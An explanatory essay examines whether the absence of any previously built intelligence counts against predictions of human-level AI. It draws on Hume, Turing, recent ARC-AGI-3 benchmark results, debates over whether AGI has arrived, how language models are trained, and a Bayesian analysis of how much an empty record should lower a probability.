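# Does the lack of precedent count against building intelligence?

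## What is the objection from lack of precedent?

The objection from lack of precedent is an argument against predictions that engineers will one day build an intelligence equal to a human's. Until the computer age, nobody had built a mind, and everything known to think was an animal whose brain had evolved and had grown in a body born of parents. Some people take this as a reason to doubt the predictions, because predicting something that has never happened requires better evidence than predicting something that happens every week.

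The objection is part of a wider debate about whether AI will remake society. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) call those who expect it to "transformationalists" and those who do not "skeptics". They argue that the two camps disagree on three questions for which there is no scientific proof either way: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether technical progress will speed up, continue steadily or stall. The objection bears most directly on the first question, but people also use it against claims about AI's timing and dangers, which causes a good deal of confusion.

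### The argument in steps

People who press the objection seldom write it out in full. With its steps in order, it looks like this:

1. Every intelligence whose origin anyone knows belongs to a creature with an evolved brain.
2. No engineer has ever built an intelligence.
3. When nothing of a certain kind has ever happened, a prediction that it will happen deserves little belief, unless the person who makes it has strong evidence of some other sort.
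4. Nobody has such evidence about building an intelligence.

Therefore, predictions that engineers will build an intelligence deserve little belief.

A single built intelligence would make the historical premises false and end the argument in this form, and people already dispute whether today's AI systems amount to one. The argument depends mostly on its rule about things that have never happened. Without its "unless" clause, the rule would have counted against the telephone, the vaccine and every other invention the day before it arrived, so nobody should hold it in that form. Once the clause is included, the argument depends on what counts as other kinds of evidence.

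The objection also depends on what "building" means. Here it means producing a system through the deliberate work of engineers, whether they specify its parts or set up a process that finds them. A baker makes bread in this sense, because she chooses the flour, the yeast and the oven, even though the yeast makes the holes in the loaf. Evolution, by contrast, doesn't need anyone with a purpose. The line between the two can blur. In the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest argues that software itself evolves, both as single programs and as whole environments that communities of users modify. Under the definition above, a program that engineers breed on purpose still counts as built. A narrower definition, on which engineers must design every part, would protect the objection from counterevidence, because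 a thinking program found by an automated search would not count as a precedent.

"Intelligence" also needs a careful definition. If it meant skill at any single mental task, a pocket calculator would qualify, and there would have been a precedent for decades. The disputed predictions are about human-level AI, a machine that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks rather than only some. A calculator does long division faster than an office clerk, but the clerk can also answer the telephone, read a contract and learn a new filing system. Fisher and Severini use a related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), for AI that matches or surpasses people "across a range of different tasks". That is a lower bar, since a range of tasks may be far fewer than nearly all of them.

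How far an absence should lower belief in a prediction depends on how surprising the absence would be if the prediction were sound. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that a courier delivered a parcel this morning, and the doorstep is empty. If this courier leaves nine parcels in ten on the step, the step will be empty one time in ten after a delivery and every time without one. The ratio is 0.1, so the empty step is strong evidence against the claim. If he always hands parcels to a neighbour, the step will be empty either way, so the ratio is 1 and the empty step is not evidence for or against a delivery.

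A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy applies this kind of reasoning to the singularity, a supposed runaway process in which machines design ever better machines. According to the post, believers in the singularity have to explain why it hasn't happened yet in a way that fits the rest of their theory. This challenge has force if their theory implies that the singularity should have happened by now, but much less if the theory holds that the necessary computers did not exist until recently.

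### Hume on where reason comes from

The factual premise predates both the computer and the theory of evolution. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave an early statement of it in his *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779. The character Cleanthes defends the argument from design, which holds that the world resembles a machine, and that since machines come from intelligent makers, the world does too. In Part VII the sceptic Philo uses the same method against him. Philo says the world looks more like an animal or a vegetable than like a watch or a knitting-loom, and that animals and vegetables come from other animals and vegetables, by what he calls generation and vegetation. If like effects have like causes, the world more probably grew from a seed or an egg, which Philo suggests could have been a comet.

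Cleanthes might answer that the power to generate must have had a designer. Philo can use the premise to reply. If Cleanthes may ask where generation came from, Philo may ask where reason came from, and the evidence on that question favours Philo. He says that reason has come from generation in innumerable cases, and that observers have found it "never to arise from any other principle".

Hume used "generation" to mean birth, and his point was that every reasoning creature had parents. The passage is about theology. Philo denies that Cleanthes has any right to treat reason as the starting point of everything else, and he makes no prediction about whether engineers can build thinking machines.

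Philo doesn't put much weight on the observation either. He has just called it a judgement from "our limited and imperfect experience", and earlier he tells Demea, the third speaker, that "we have no data to establish any system of cosmogony", or theory of how the world began. He says that reason, instinct, generation and vegetation are the sources of order that people happen to meet in "this little corner of the world", and that a traveller from planet to planet might find many more. He imagines a planet of spiders, whose inhabitants would think it obvious that the universe came out of a spider's belly. So Hume provides the fact on which the objection rests and, within a page or two, a serious reason for caution about extending it, because a regularity in a small sample may reflect only where the observer lives.

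### Modern versions

Turing (1950) described similar reasoning in people who doubted that machines could think. They claimed that no machine would ever be kind, fall in love, learn from experience, or do something really new. Turing remarked that people usually offer no support for such claims, and he suspected that the claims were based on induction. A person sees thousands of machines, all of them ugly and each good for one narrow purpose, and concludes that machines must be like that. Turing thought this was a poor sample. He attributed many of the limits to the very small storage capacity of the machines people had seen so far, and he compared the reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

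Turing opposed this objection, but the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) holds it, at least in part, in *The AI Cargo Cult*. He lists five assumptions behind the fear of superhuman AI, including that people can make human intelligence in silicon, and says that no evidence so far supports any of them, though they may turn out to be true. Part of his case is that any general-purpose computer can in theory run any computation, but only with unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. In real time, Kelly argues, what a thing is made of affects the kind of thinking it can do well, and the only way to get very human-like thought is to run it on something very like living tissue. He adds that people also think with the nerves of the gut and the rest of the body.

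Kelly also appeals to the engineering record. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class outrun and outlift any human, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything, and he expects the same of artificial minds. He grants that narrow artificial minds exist and already exceed people in some respects. He was writing more than five years before ChatGPT appeared, so his remarks about "evidence to date" cover only the evidence available then.

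Fisher and Severini attribute a bolder version to two philosophers of mind, John Searle and Colin McGinn. In their paraphrase, intelligence has emerged only from biological evolution, so something in the biological process probably makes non-biological intelligence impossible. This may make both men sound more inductive than they were. Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese room of 1980, concerns the gap between manipulating symbols by rule and understanding what they mean, and it doesn't depend on the historical record.

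Still, the reasoning in the paraphrase is worth considering, and Kelly's point about bodies strengthens it. All thinkers known before the computer share many features. They are alive, consist of cells, grew up, have bodies to keep going, and have ancestors that went through hundreds of millions of years of selection. Nobody knows for certain which of these features intelligence depends on. An engineer who leaves most of them out is assuming that none of the missing ones matters, and (if the historical premises hold) has no past case in which that assumption proved correct. The objection therefore rests on the pattern that intelligence has arisen a great many times and always in the same way, not just on the fact that something has not happened yet.

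### Four different conclusions

The statement that predictions of a built intelligence "deserve little belief" can stand for at least four claims, and people slide between them:

- Nobody can build an intelligence, because something in nature rules it out.
- Engineers could build one in principle, but they never will.
- Engineers will not build one soon.
- Nobody can say how a built intelligence would behave.

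If the laws of nature rule out building an intelligence, engineers will not build one soon, but a long wait is not a sign that building one is impossible. The claim about behaviour is separate, since someone may be sure that engineers will build an intelligence next year and still think that nobody can say what it would do.

Of these claims, impossibility is the hardest to support from a lack of precedent, because there would also be no precedent if building intelligence were merely difficult. Some who defend the claim argue on other grounds. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues from mathematics that AGI is impossible, because its makers would have to model systems that mathematics cannot adequately model.

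The usual reply to a claim of impossibility is an existence proof, an actual case of the thing in question. If a neighbour with the same narrow staircase has the same model of sofa upstairs, the sofa will fit up the stairs, but this doesn't prove that two particular friends will get it there, or when. The essay *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, which warns against complacency about superintelligence, uses the human brain as an existence proof. It argues that brains produce intelligence, so physics allows it, so engineers can probably invent a machine that produces it too. The last step goes from what is possible to what is probable, so it needs separate support. The essay bases this step on the long record of cases in which scientists explained or copied something that had seemed mysterious, such as Friedrich Wöhler's synthesis of urea, a component of urine, in 1828.

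Cost and complexity are more relevant to the claim that engineers will never build intelligence than to the claim that it is impossible. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) makes this distinction when it calls a digital simulation of human biology and of the evolution of human society "likely impossible" but "certainly infeasible", and far harder than the factoring of large numbers on which modern encryption relies. Kelly argues that the closer an artificial brain comes to human tissue, the more sense it makes just to produce a human, which takes nine months. Both arguments count against copying a human being, but much less against building a machine that matches people at cognitive tasks by some other route, as aeroplanes, in Kelly's example, fly without flapping.

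Many people who doubt the forecasts doubt only the dates. In Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, the interviewer suggests to a sceptic that he is arguing from AI's track record so far. The sceptic answers that he "100%" believes smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that current large language models cannot reach human level because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. But he does expect human-level AI eventually. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes him as saying in 2024 that it "will take several years if not a decade", though it could take much longer.

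The claim about behaviour raises a different difficulty. Forecasters usually start from a reference class, the set of past cases with which they compare a new one. An insurer estimating a driver's risk of a crash looks at other drivers in the same city, and then perhaps at those of the same age or with the same type of car. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give this example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and argue that no such class exists for human extinction through AI. Other writers have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these can be used to predict whether people will develop a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They allow that this is a matter of degree, since no event has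 one clearly correct reference class. They conclude that governments should not base policy on such probabilities, which is a much narrower claim than that the extinction will not happen.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that numerical forecasts at least let people track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a record would carry over to extinction. They point out that forecasting elections accurately doesn't make someone credible about an alien landing. If they are right, the lack of precedent undermines confident reassurance as much as confident alarm, because someone who says a built intelligence would surely be docile has no more past cases to go on than someone who says it would surely be dangerous.

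## Is it still true that no intelligence has been built?

A counterexample to the objection's historical premises must be both intelligent and built. That rules out pocket calculators, which aren't intelligent, and children, whose parents don't build them in any sense an engineer would recognise. The obvious candidates in late 2026 are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and now write software, do mathematics and operate computers.

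People arguing about these models often conflate the two requirements. Someone who complains that a chatbot only repeats what people wrote may mean that it isn't intelligent, or that its intelligence really belongs to those people. The first complaint is about what the models can do, and the second is about how they got that ability.

### What recent tests have found

A language model may do well on an exam because it saw similar questions in training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence, tried to avoid this with the games it describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). They are turn-based puzzles that involve no language or outside knowledge and come without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do by trying them, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests on about 500 members of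 the public, whom the foundation did not select for skill at puzzles. Every game was solved by some players, though not necessarily by all of them.

AI systems did very badly when the games came out in March 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.37%, and Grok-4.20, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored zero, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize scores inefficiency harshly. For each level, it divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed and squares the result, so a model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 earns 1% rather than 10%. A model gets no bonus for using fewer actions than a person.

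Scores then rose fast. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize had meanwhile relaxed the human baseline from the second-best of ten first-time players to the median player who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that, under the old baseline, one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score. Even if the median player took twice as many actions as the second-best, the change would at most quadruple the score on a completed level, so it accounts for little of the rise from under 1%.

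Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, which is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. The extra memory makes a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With similar memory features, Sol solved all six levels.

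Which harness is fairer depends on the question. A clever harness can contain the engineers' own intelligence. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter lets a model retain its recent thinking, as the human players could, rather than giving it puzzle-solving tricks. But the standard harness is the same for every company's models, so it is the right one for comparing them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the outlet's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, when the like-for-like figure for Astra was 62.7%.

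With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions, because it thought a machine able to finish a game might still need far more exploration than a person. It still doesn't call Astra an AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

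Opus 5 and Astra both appeared after the format of the games had become public, so their makers could also have trained them on similar puzzles without seeing the private ones. Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less on those games than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. No one has run a similar check on Astra, so the same doubt applies to it.

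Mathematics provides a different kind of evidence, since a model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. OpenAI credits Sol with settling the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks of points and lines that mathematicians posed in the 1970s. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also claims 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems that specialists wrote to test AI. Both claims come from the company that sells the models. But OpenAI was also puzzled that a model with Sol's record in mathematics scored so low on games that untrained people can solve.

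Research as a whole is harder than solving a problem that someone else has stated clearly. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported giving open-ended research questions to AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps on their own. The agents managed the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions before them rejected the results. The study came out before Astra, so it can't show what the newest systems would do. It does show why a list of solved problems is not enough to establish human-level AI, since a researcher also has to judge which results are worth having.

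### The case that general intelligence has arrived

Some people in the industry say that AGI already exists. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that it had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test.

A much more careful case had appeared in *Nature* in February, before any of the high scores on ARC-AGI-3. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. The four work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This standard is about as demanding as the one for human-level AI.

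They then reject requirements that people impose on machines but not on each other. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, since experts make mistakes, or mastery of every field, since nobody has it. It also doesn't have to work like a human brain or exceed human ability. They then consider evidence at three levels of increasing difficulty. The first is ordinary conversation, where they can point to a March 2025 test in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people ever achieve. They conclude that leading models have passed the first two levels,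 and that requiring the third would disqualify nearly everyone.

They judge machines as people judge one another, by words and actions and not by examining the brain. They answer objections by the same standard. They argue that a model's lack of a body doesn't rule out intelligence, since people would credit an alien with intelligence if it communicated only by radio. They also answer the objection that models learn from far more examples than children do, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year.

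The philosophers who discussed the article under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* found several gaps in it. Daniel Story noticed that its definition of general intelligence seems to change. It starts as the ability to do nearly all the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but when critics mention tasks that involve movement and the physical world, the authors dismiss the demand as a bias towards humans. Without those tasks, the standard is closer to nearly everything a person can do through a keyboard, which would still be extraordinary but is lower than the original standard. Will Conner made a similar complaint about goals. The authors accept that current models don't form their own goals, and compare them to an oracle that answers only when asked. Conner thinks that forming new goals in new situations may be a necessary part of general intelligence, and that the comparison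 doesn't show otherwise.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, criticised the use of behaviour to test for intelligence. He imagines an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. A machine that looked up its answers there would hold a perfect conversation without being intelligent, so intelligence can't consist of behaviour. Behaviour can still be evidence of intelligence, he says, but its strength depends on what else people know about its source. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance is no longer enough if she learns that many people have been making imitation fruit. In the same way, Maudlin thinks good answers are weaker evidence of intelligence when they come from a computer that a team of engineers built than when they come from a human, or even from a silicon alien that had evolved.

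Maudlin here doubts that a machine is intelligent because it was engineered, whereas in the objection from lack of precedent, the record is a reason to doubt that engineers will ever build an intelligence. Combining the two can be circular. If an engineered origin always outweighed behaviour, no machine could ever count as a precedent, and the record would stay empty whatever engineers achieved. Maudlin's reasoning avoids this as long as the weight he gives to origin depends on how easily an unintelligent imitation could produce the same behaviour, which a likelihood ratio measures. A system that only imitates people is fairly likely to converse politely, so polite conversation doesn't favour intelligence by much. Such a system is much less likely to work out the rules of a game that nobody has shown it.

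The table doesn't help much in estimating that probability. Maudlin accepts that it might have to be larger than the visible universe, and says he was making only a conceptual point. Real models are far smaller, so they must do something other than look up stored replies. ARC Prize's records show that Astra, while playing, kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact notation. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote programs for individual games, including one that checked its predictions against what happened. A model's notes may not reveal everything that produces its moves, but these look more like the result of having a theory of the game than like recall.

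Critics also disagree about what a test score measures. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts a 2019 argument by François Chollet, the creator of the ARC tests. He said that benchmarks measure skill, and that with enough training data developers can raise a system's skill without giving it any general ability to reason. A high score on unfamiliar games is therefore a better answer to him than a high score on a law exam, although Ning's results suggest that developers may be able to get some of that score through training too. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) claims more broadly that better benchmark scores are no evidence that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because available benchmarks don't cover all of them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* adds that recent audits of testing methods seriously undermine the empirical case.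 These are good reasons not to treat 62.7% as a measure of progress towards a human mind. They have less force against a proof of an open conjecture, which mathematicians can check without trusting any benchmark.

### Uneven abilities

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that intelligence is not a single quantity like height. If they are right, a system that may have solved a famous problem in mathematics can fail at a simple game without contradiction. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and nobody has a principled way to list and weight them all. Suppose one examiner's test has eight desk tasks and two that need hands, and another's has two desk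 tasks and eight that need hands. A machine that can do all the desk tasks and none of the others scores 80% on the first test and 20% on the second, and neither examiner has made a mistake.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect machine intelligence to remain "strange", combining abilities and failures in patterns that people don't see in one another. One of their examples is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Changes to a picture that no human eye would notice can make the program give an absurd label. Critics have taken this as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare it to an optical illusion, which exposes a quirk of human vision but doesn't show that people can't see. They conclude that neither a bizarre failure on one kind of task nor an excellent result on one, such as an IQ test, shows whether a machine has general intelligence.

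*Turing cycles*, a blog reply to the *Nature* article from 2026, similarly concludes that the phrase "human-level intelligence" covers several overlapping abilities, so the answer to the article's question may be yes in one sense and no in another. This seems right, and it means that people could disagree for years about whether an intelligence has been built without any of them being mistaken about what the machines can do.

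The unevenness also weakens the objection. Its factual premise is impressive because it covers apes, crows and octopuses as well as people, but none of these animals matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. If an octopus counts as intelligent because it can open a jar and find its way home, it is hard to see why a program that learns an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people doesn't count. If intelligence requires the full human range, the animals don't count either, which leaves one species and perhaps a few extinct relatives. That is still a fact about where human-level intelligence has come from, but it is no longer a pattern repeated in many separate branches of life. A critic could say, as Maudlin might, that octopuses have some inner quality that programs lack, but then the argument would depend on a theory of what intelligence is, which the historical record alone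 doesn't supply.

### How engineers train a model

Engineers write a program that searches for the rules by which a language model produces its answers, instead of writing those rules themselves. Before running the program, they choose the model's architecture (the pattern of calculations that turns an input into an output), the data the model will learn from, and the objective, a formula that measures how wrong an output is. The architecture contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which the training program sets.

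The method that sets them is gradient descent. For a model that learns from text, it works like this:

1. The program gives every weight a random starting value, so the model's first outputs are nonsense.
2. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. (Strictly, it deals in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)
3. The program looks up the word that really came next and calculates the error. The usual measure, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. A probability of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7.
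4. For each weight, the program calculates how much the error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The complete list of these slopes is the gradient.
5. The program moves every weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the error.
6. It repeats the process on more text, an enormous number of times.

Each step replaces a weight *w* with *w* − *η* × (slope of the error), where *η* is a small number that engineers choose to control the size of the step. Suppose a model has a single weight and multiplies its input by *w*, which starts at 1. For an input of 2, the right answer is 6, but the model outputs 2. If the error is the square of the difference, it is 16, and its slope is −16. With *η* at 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The model now outputs 3.6, and the error drops to 5.76. After another step, the weight is 2.28 and the error is about 2.07. The weight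 keeps moving towards 3, although nobody entered that number or programmed the model to multiply by it.

A large language model does the same with billions of weights or more. Predicting the next word of a detective story, a tax form or a proof requires very different abilities, and any set of weights that provides them lowers the error. Engineers don't specify which set training should find. After this stage, they usually adjust the weights further using examples of good answers and people's ratings of the model's replies.

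People sometimes describe a large language model as just a next-word predictor. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts this as an accurate description of the mechanism but not as a complete account of the system. Similarly, it is accurate to say that a pianist only presses keys, but this leaves out how hard it is to choose the right ones.

### Grown or designed

One reply is that nobody built these systems, because they grew. This has some truth in it. Bridge builders are expected to understand why their bridges stand, whereas Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, says that engineers have built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful".

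People can build something that partly forms by itself, as a baker does with a loaf that rises. But they count as its builders only if they choose enough about it, or parents would count as the builders of their children. Parents start a process that they inherited whole, and they set neither the plan of the brain nor the standard by which it improves. Dog breeders choose more, since they decide which dogs will have puppies and may select for cleverness, but they begin with an animal that already has a working brain. The engineers behind a language model begin with random numbers. They choose the plan of the network, what it learns from and what counts as an improvement, and they can stop, change any of these and start again.

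Under the narrower definition, on which engineers must design every part, it would still be true that no intelligence has been built, but the objection would no longer bear on the predictions that people dispute. Companies that say they will build human-level AI intend to train it. If they succeed, human-level AI will exist even though nobody designed its parts. The lack of understanding matters far more for predicting how such a system will behave, since a designer's knowledge of the parts is one of the usual grounds for predicting what the whole will do.

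Engineers have also made a little progress with a more traditional approach. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program with no neural network, whose reasoning a person can read from beginning to end. It scored 13.33%, at a cost of a few thousandths of a cent per puzzle, on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC test in which the solver must find the rule behind a few small coloured grids. The result is self-published and far below the 90.4% that Opus 5 reached on the same benchmark, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. Even this program searches for its answers, generating candidate rules and keeping those that describe the examples most compactly. The difference between designed and grown systems may therefore be one of degree, since in both cases people write a search that finds the solution.

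### Borrowed from human text

Another reply is that engineers built the machine but took its intelligence from elsewhere. A language model learns from books, letters, computer code and arguments produced by people with evolved brains. On this view, the model is not an independent case of intelligence, just as a recording of a singer is not another singer.

The reply explains why models speak human languages, know human history and tend to reason as humans do. It also fits the observation that they do best where there is plenty of written material. If machines could get intelligence only from humans, they should do poorly whenever they have no human examples to draw on.

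AlphaZero is an old but clear test of the claim that no intelligence has been built. DeepMind introduced it in 2017 as a single learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, but AlphaZero received only the rules. Its network began with random weights, so at first it played almost at random. It then played against itself, using the network to guide a search through possible moves. After each batch of games, gradient descent adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search selected and the result of each game. The improved network strengthened the search, which then produced better games for training. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

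So a machine can become better than any human without human examples, at least in chess. People invented the game, but nobody showed AlphaZero how to play it well. However, AlphaZero could only play board games, which suit this method unusually well. The rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games quickly, and the result is always clear. Running a school or settling a family quarrel has none of these features. AlphaZero therefore refutes the claim that all machine skill is copied from people, but not the claim that general intelligence in machines has been copied from them.

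A smaller case, CompressARC, comes closer to general reasoning. This system by Isaac Liao and colleagues, which won an award from ARC Prize, trains from scratch on one puzzle at a time, without outside data. It solves roughly 20 to 34% of the puzzles in the first ARC test and about 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Opus 5 scores 97.5% on the first test. CompressARC is tiny, so some of that difference must come from size, and the difference doesn't measure how much human text contributes. But no system trained without human material comes near the breadth of those trained on it.

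Whether AI's reliance on human text matters depends on the prediction. It would be a serious problem for a claim that engineers will build a mind without such text, but engineers have the text, and predictions of human-level AI don't require them to do without it. People also rely heavily on others. A mathematician learns from books that other people wrote, and a child who grew up without language or company would not reach most of what adults call intelligence. People differ from machines, though, because the human brain comes ready to learn from others, and because humanity as a whole worked out its languages and sciences with nobody to copy from.

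A recording can't sing a new song, so the comparison with a recording fails if a model can produce something that its training text did not contain. A solution to an open conjecture would be an example, if it holds up. Current models also learn in ways other than imitation. In reinforcement learning, which OpenAI lists among the methods behind Astra, a model makes attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. If a program can check the answer to a mathematical problem, the model can improve by solving it in a way that no person has written down. This is closer to how AlphaZero learned, although the model, unlike AlphaZero, starts from what it has already learned from people.

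### Training compared with natural selection

Gradient descent and natural selection both produce abilities without understanding them. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses this comparison to argue against the view that engineers must understand intelligence before they can make it. Natural selection produced human beings without understanding anything. This shows that understanding is not strictly necessary, but it leaves open whether a particular training method will get as far as selection did.

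Evolution and gradient descent both make many small changes and keep what does better by some standard, but they find the changes differently. Mutations happen regardless of whether they help, and those that do help spread over generations because their carriers leave more descendants. Gradient descent calculates from the error which way each weight should move and then moves them all at once, so it doesn't need to try out variants and discard the failures. That is an enormous advantage, but only where engineers can state the error as a formula whose slope they can calculate.

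They also act on different things. Selection changes genes, and genes don't list the connections of a finished brain. The human genome has about three billion letters, while the brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, so the genes can provide only a general plan and some rules for growth and learning. Childhood does the rest. Gradient descent sets the final connections directly. Training a language model is therefore partly like the evolution of a species and partly like the education of one member of it, which is a reason to be careful with any argument that treats it as simply one or the other. (What it would cost in computing to repeat evolution itself is a separate question.)

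Whether anyone built the result depends on who sets the standard. No one decided that reproduction should be the test for animals, or that brains would be a good way to pass it. But engineers decide what a model should get better at, and they pay for the computers because they want the result.

The premise that intelligence comes only from evolution would still hold if training counted as evolution in another medium, but it would then be no reason to doubt that engineers can produce intelligence. Evolution would include a process that engineers can set up in a data centre, aim at a target and run again if the results are poor.

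### What still has no precedent

When Hume's Philo said that reason had only ever come from generation, nobody could have shown him a counterexample. There is now a machine that works out the rules of games that are new to it. The objection is therefore false if it means that engineers have never built anything that reasons, or that every system able to solve unfamiliar problems has an evolved brain. Someone can still deny that Astra is intelligent, but they now have to explain what intelligence requires beyond such abilities, and they can't do that by counting past cases.

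No machine has clearly reached human-level intelligence, which would mean matching people across nearly all cognitive tasks. People who say that one has tend to leave out tasks that need a body, a long memory or goals of one's own. Kelly's observation that no single machine beats an average person at everything is still true. No known machine has acquired broad intelligence without learning from human work either, though only people who predict that kind of machine need such a precedent.

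## How much should an empty record lower a probability?

No one has built human-level AI yet. Its absence counts against the prediction only to the extent that the prediction gave us reason to expect it by now. We can partly calculate how much this should lower the probability, and the reduction is usually smaller than the objection suggests.

### When an absence is evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief after an observation. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds. Suppose an actuary gives odds of 1 to 1 that human-level AI is feasible, meaning that engineers would eventually build it if they kept trying. If it is infeasible, the record is certain to be empty. If it is feasible, there is some chance *s* that engineers would have succeeded by now, so the chance of an empty record is 1 − *s*. The likelihood ratio of an empty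 record is therefore (1 − *s*)/1, or 1 − *s*.

In 1900 there were no electronic computers, and *s* was practically zero. An empty record was about equally likely under both hypotheses, so the ratio was about 1, and an actuary who started at 50% had no reason to change that estimate. The centuries in which nobody built a mind should therefore barely lower the probability.

Suppose, for illustration, that if building intelligence is feasible, engineers had a 30% chance of succeeding by 2026. The ratio is then 0.7, the actuary's odds become 0.7 to 1, and her probability falls from 50% to 0.7/1.7, or about 41%. A starting probability of 90% would have fallen to 86%, and one of 10% to 7%.

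To fall from 50% to 9%, she would have to put *s* at 90%, and to fall to 1%, at 99%. Anyone who bases strong doubt on the record alone is therefore in the awkward position of holding that if human-level AI were possible, engineers would almost certainly have built it already. Many sceptics believe nearly the opposite, that the problem is far harder than optimists imagine. But the harder it is, the less surprising seventy years of failure would be even if human-level AI is possible.

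An empty record may hardly lower the probability that engineers can build an intelligence and still count heavily against the claim that they will do it soon. Suppose an optimist explains the failures by saying that *s* was only 1% over the past seventy years. The empty record then barely affects her belief that building an intelligence is feasible. But if every year is alike, the same assumption gives a chance of about 0.14% for the next ten years. To expect success soon, she needs some reason to think that the coming decade will differ from the earlier ones, such as a great increase in computing power.

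### A hundred billion evolved minds

The objection can seem stronger than this because evolution has produced so many minds. Roughly a hundred billion people have lived, and all of them had parents. If each counted as a separate test of the rule that minds come only from evolution, the rule would be among the best confirmed in science.

Some formulas for induction do give such results. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) discusses the British biologist's method for patterns without known exceptions, which starts by giving some weight to the hypothesis that there are no exceptions at all. If that starting weight is one half, the chance that the next case breaks the pattern, after *n* cases that fit it, is 1/(*n* + 2)². After a hundred billion people, that is about one in 10²². Without the special hypothesis, the chance is still only about one in a hundred billion.

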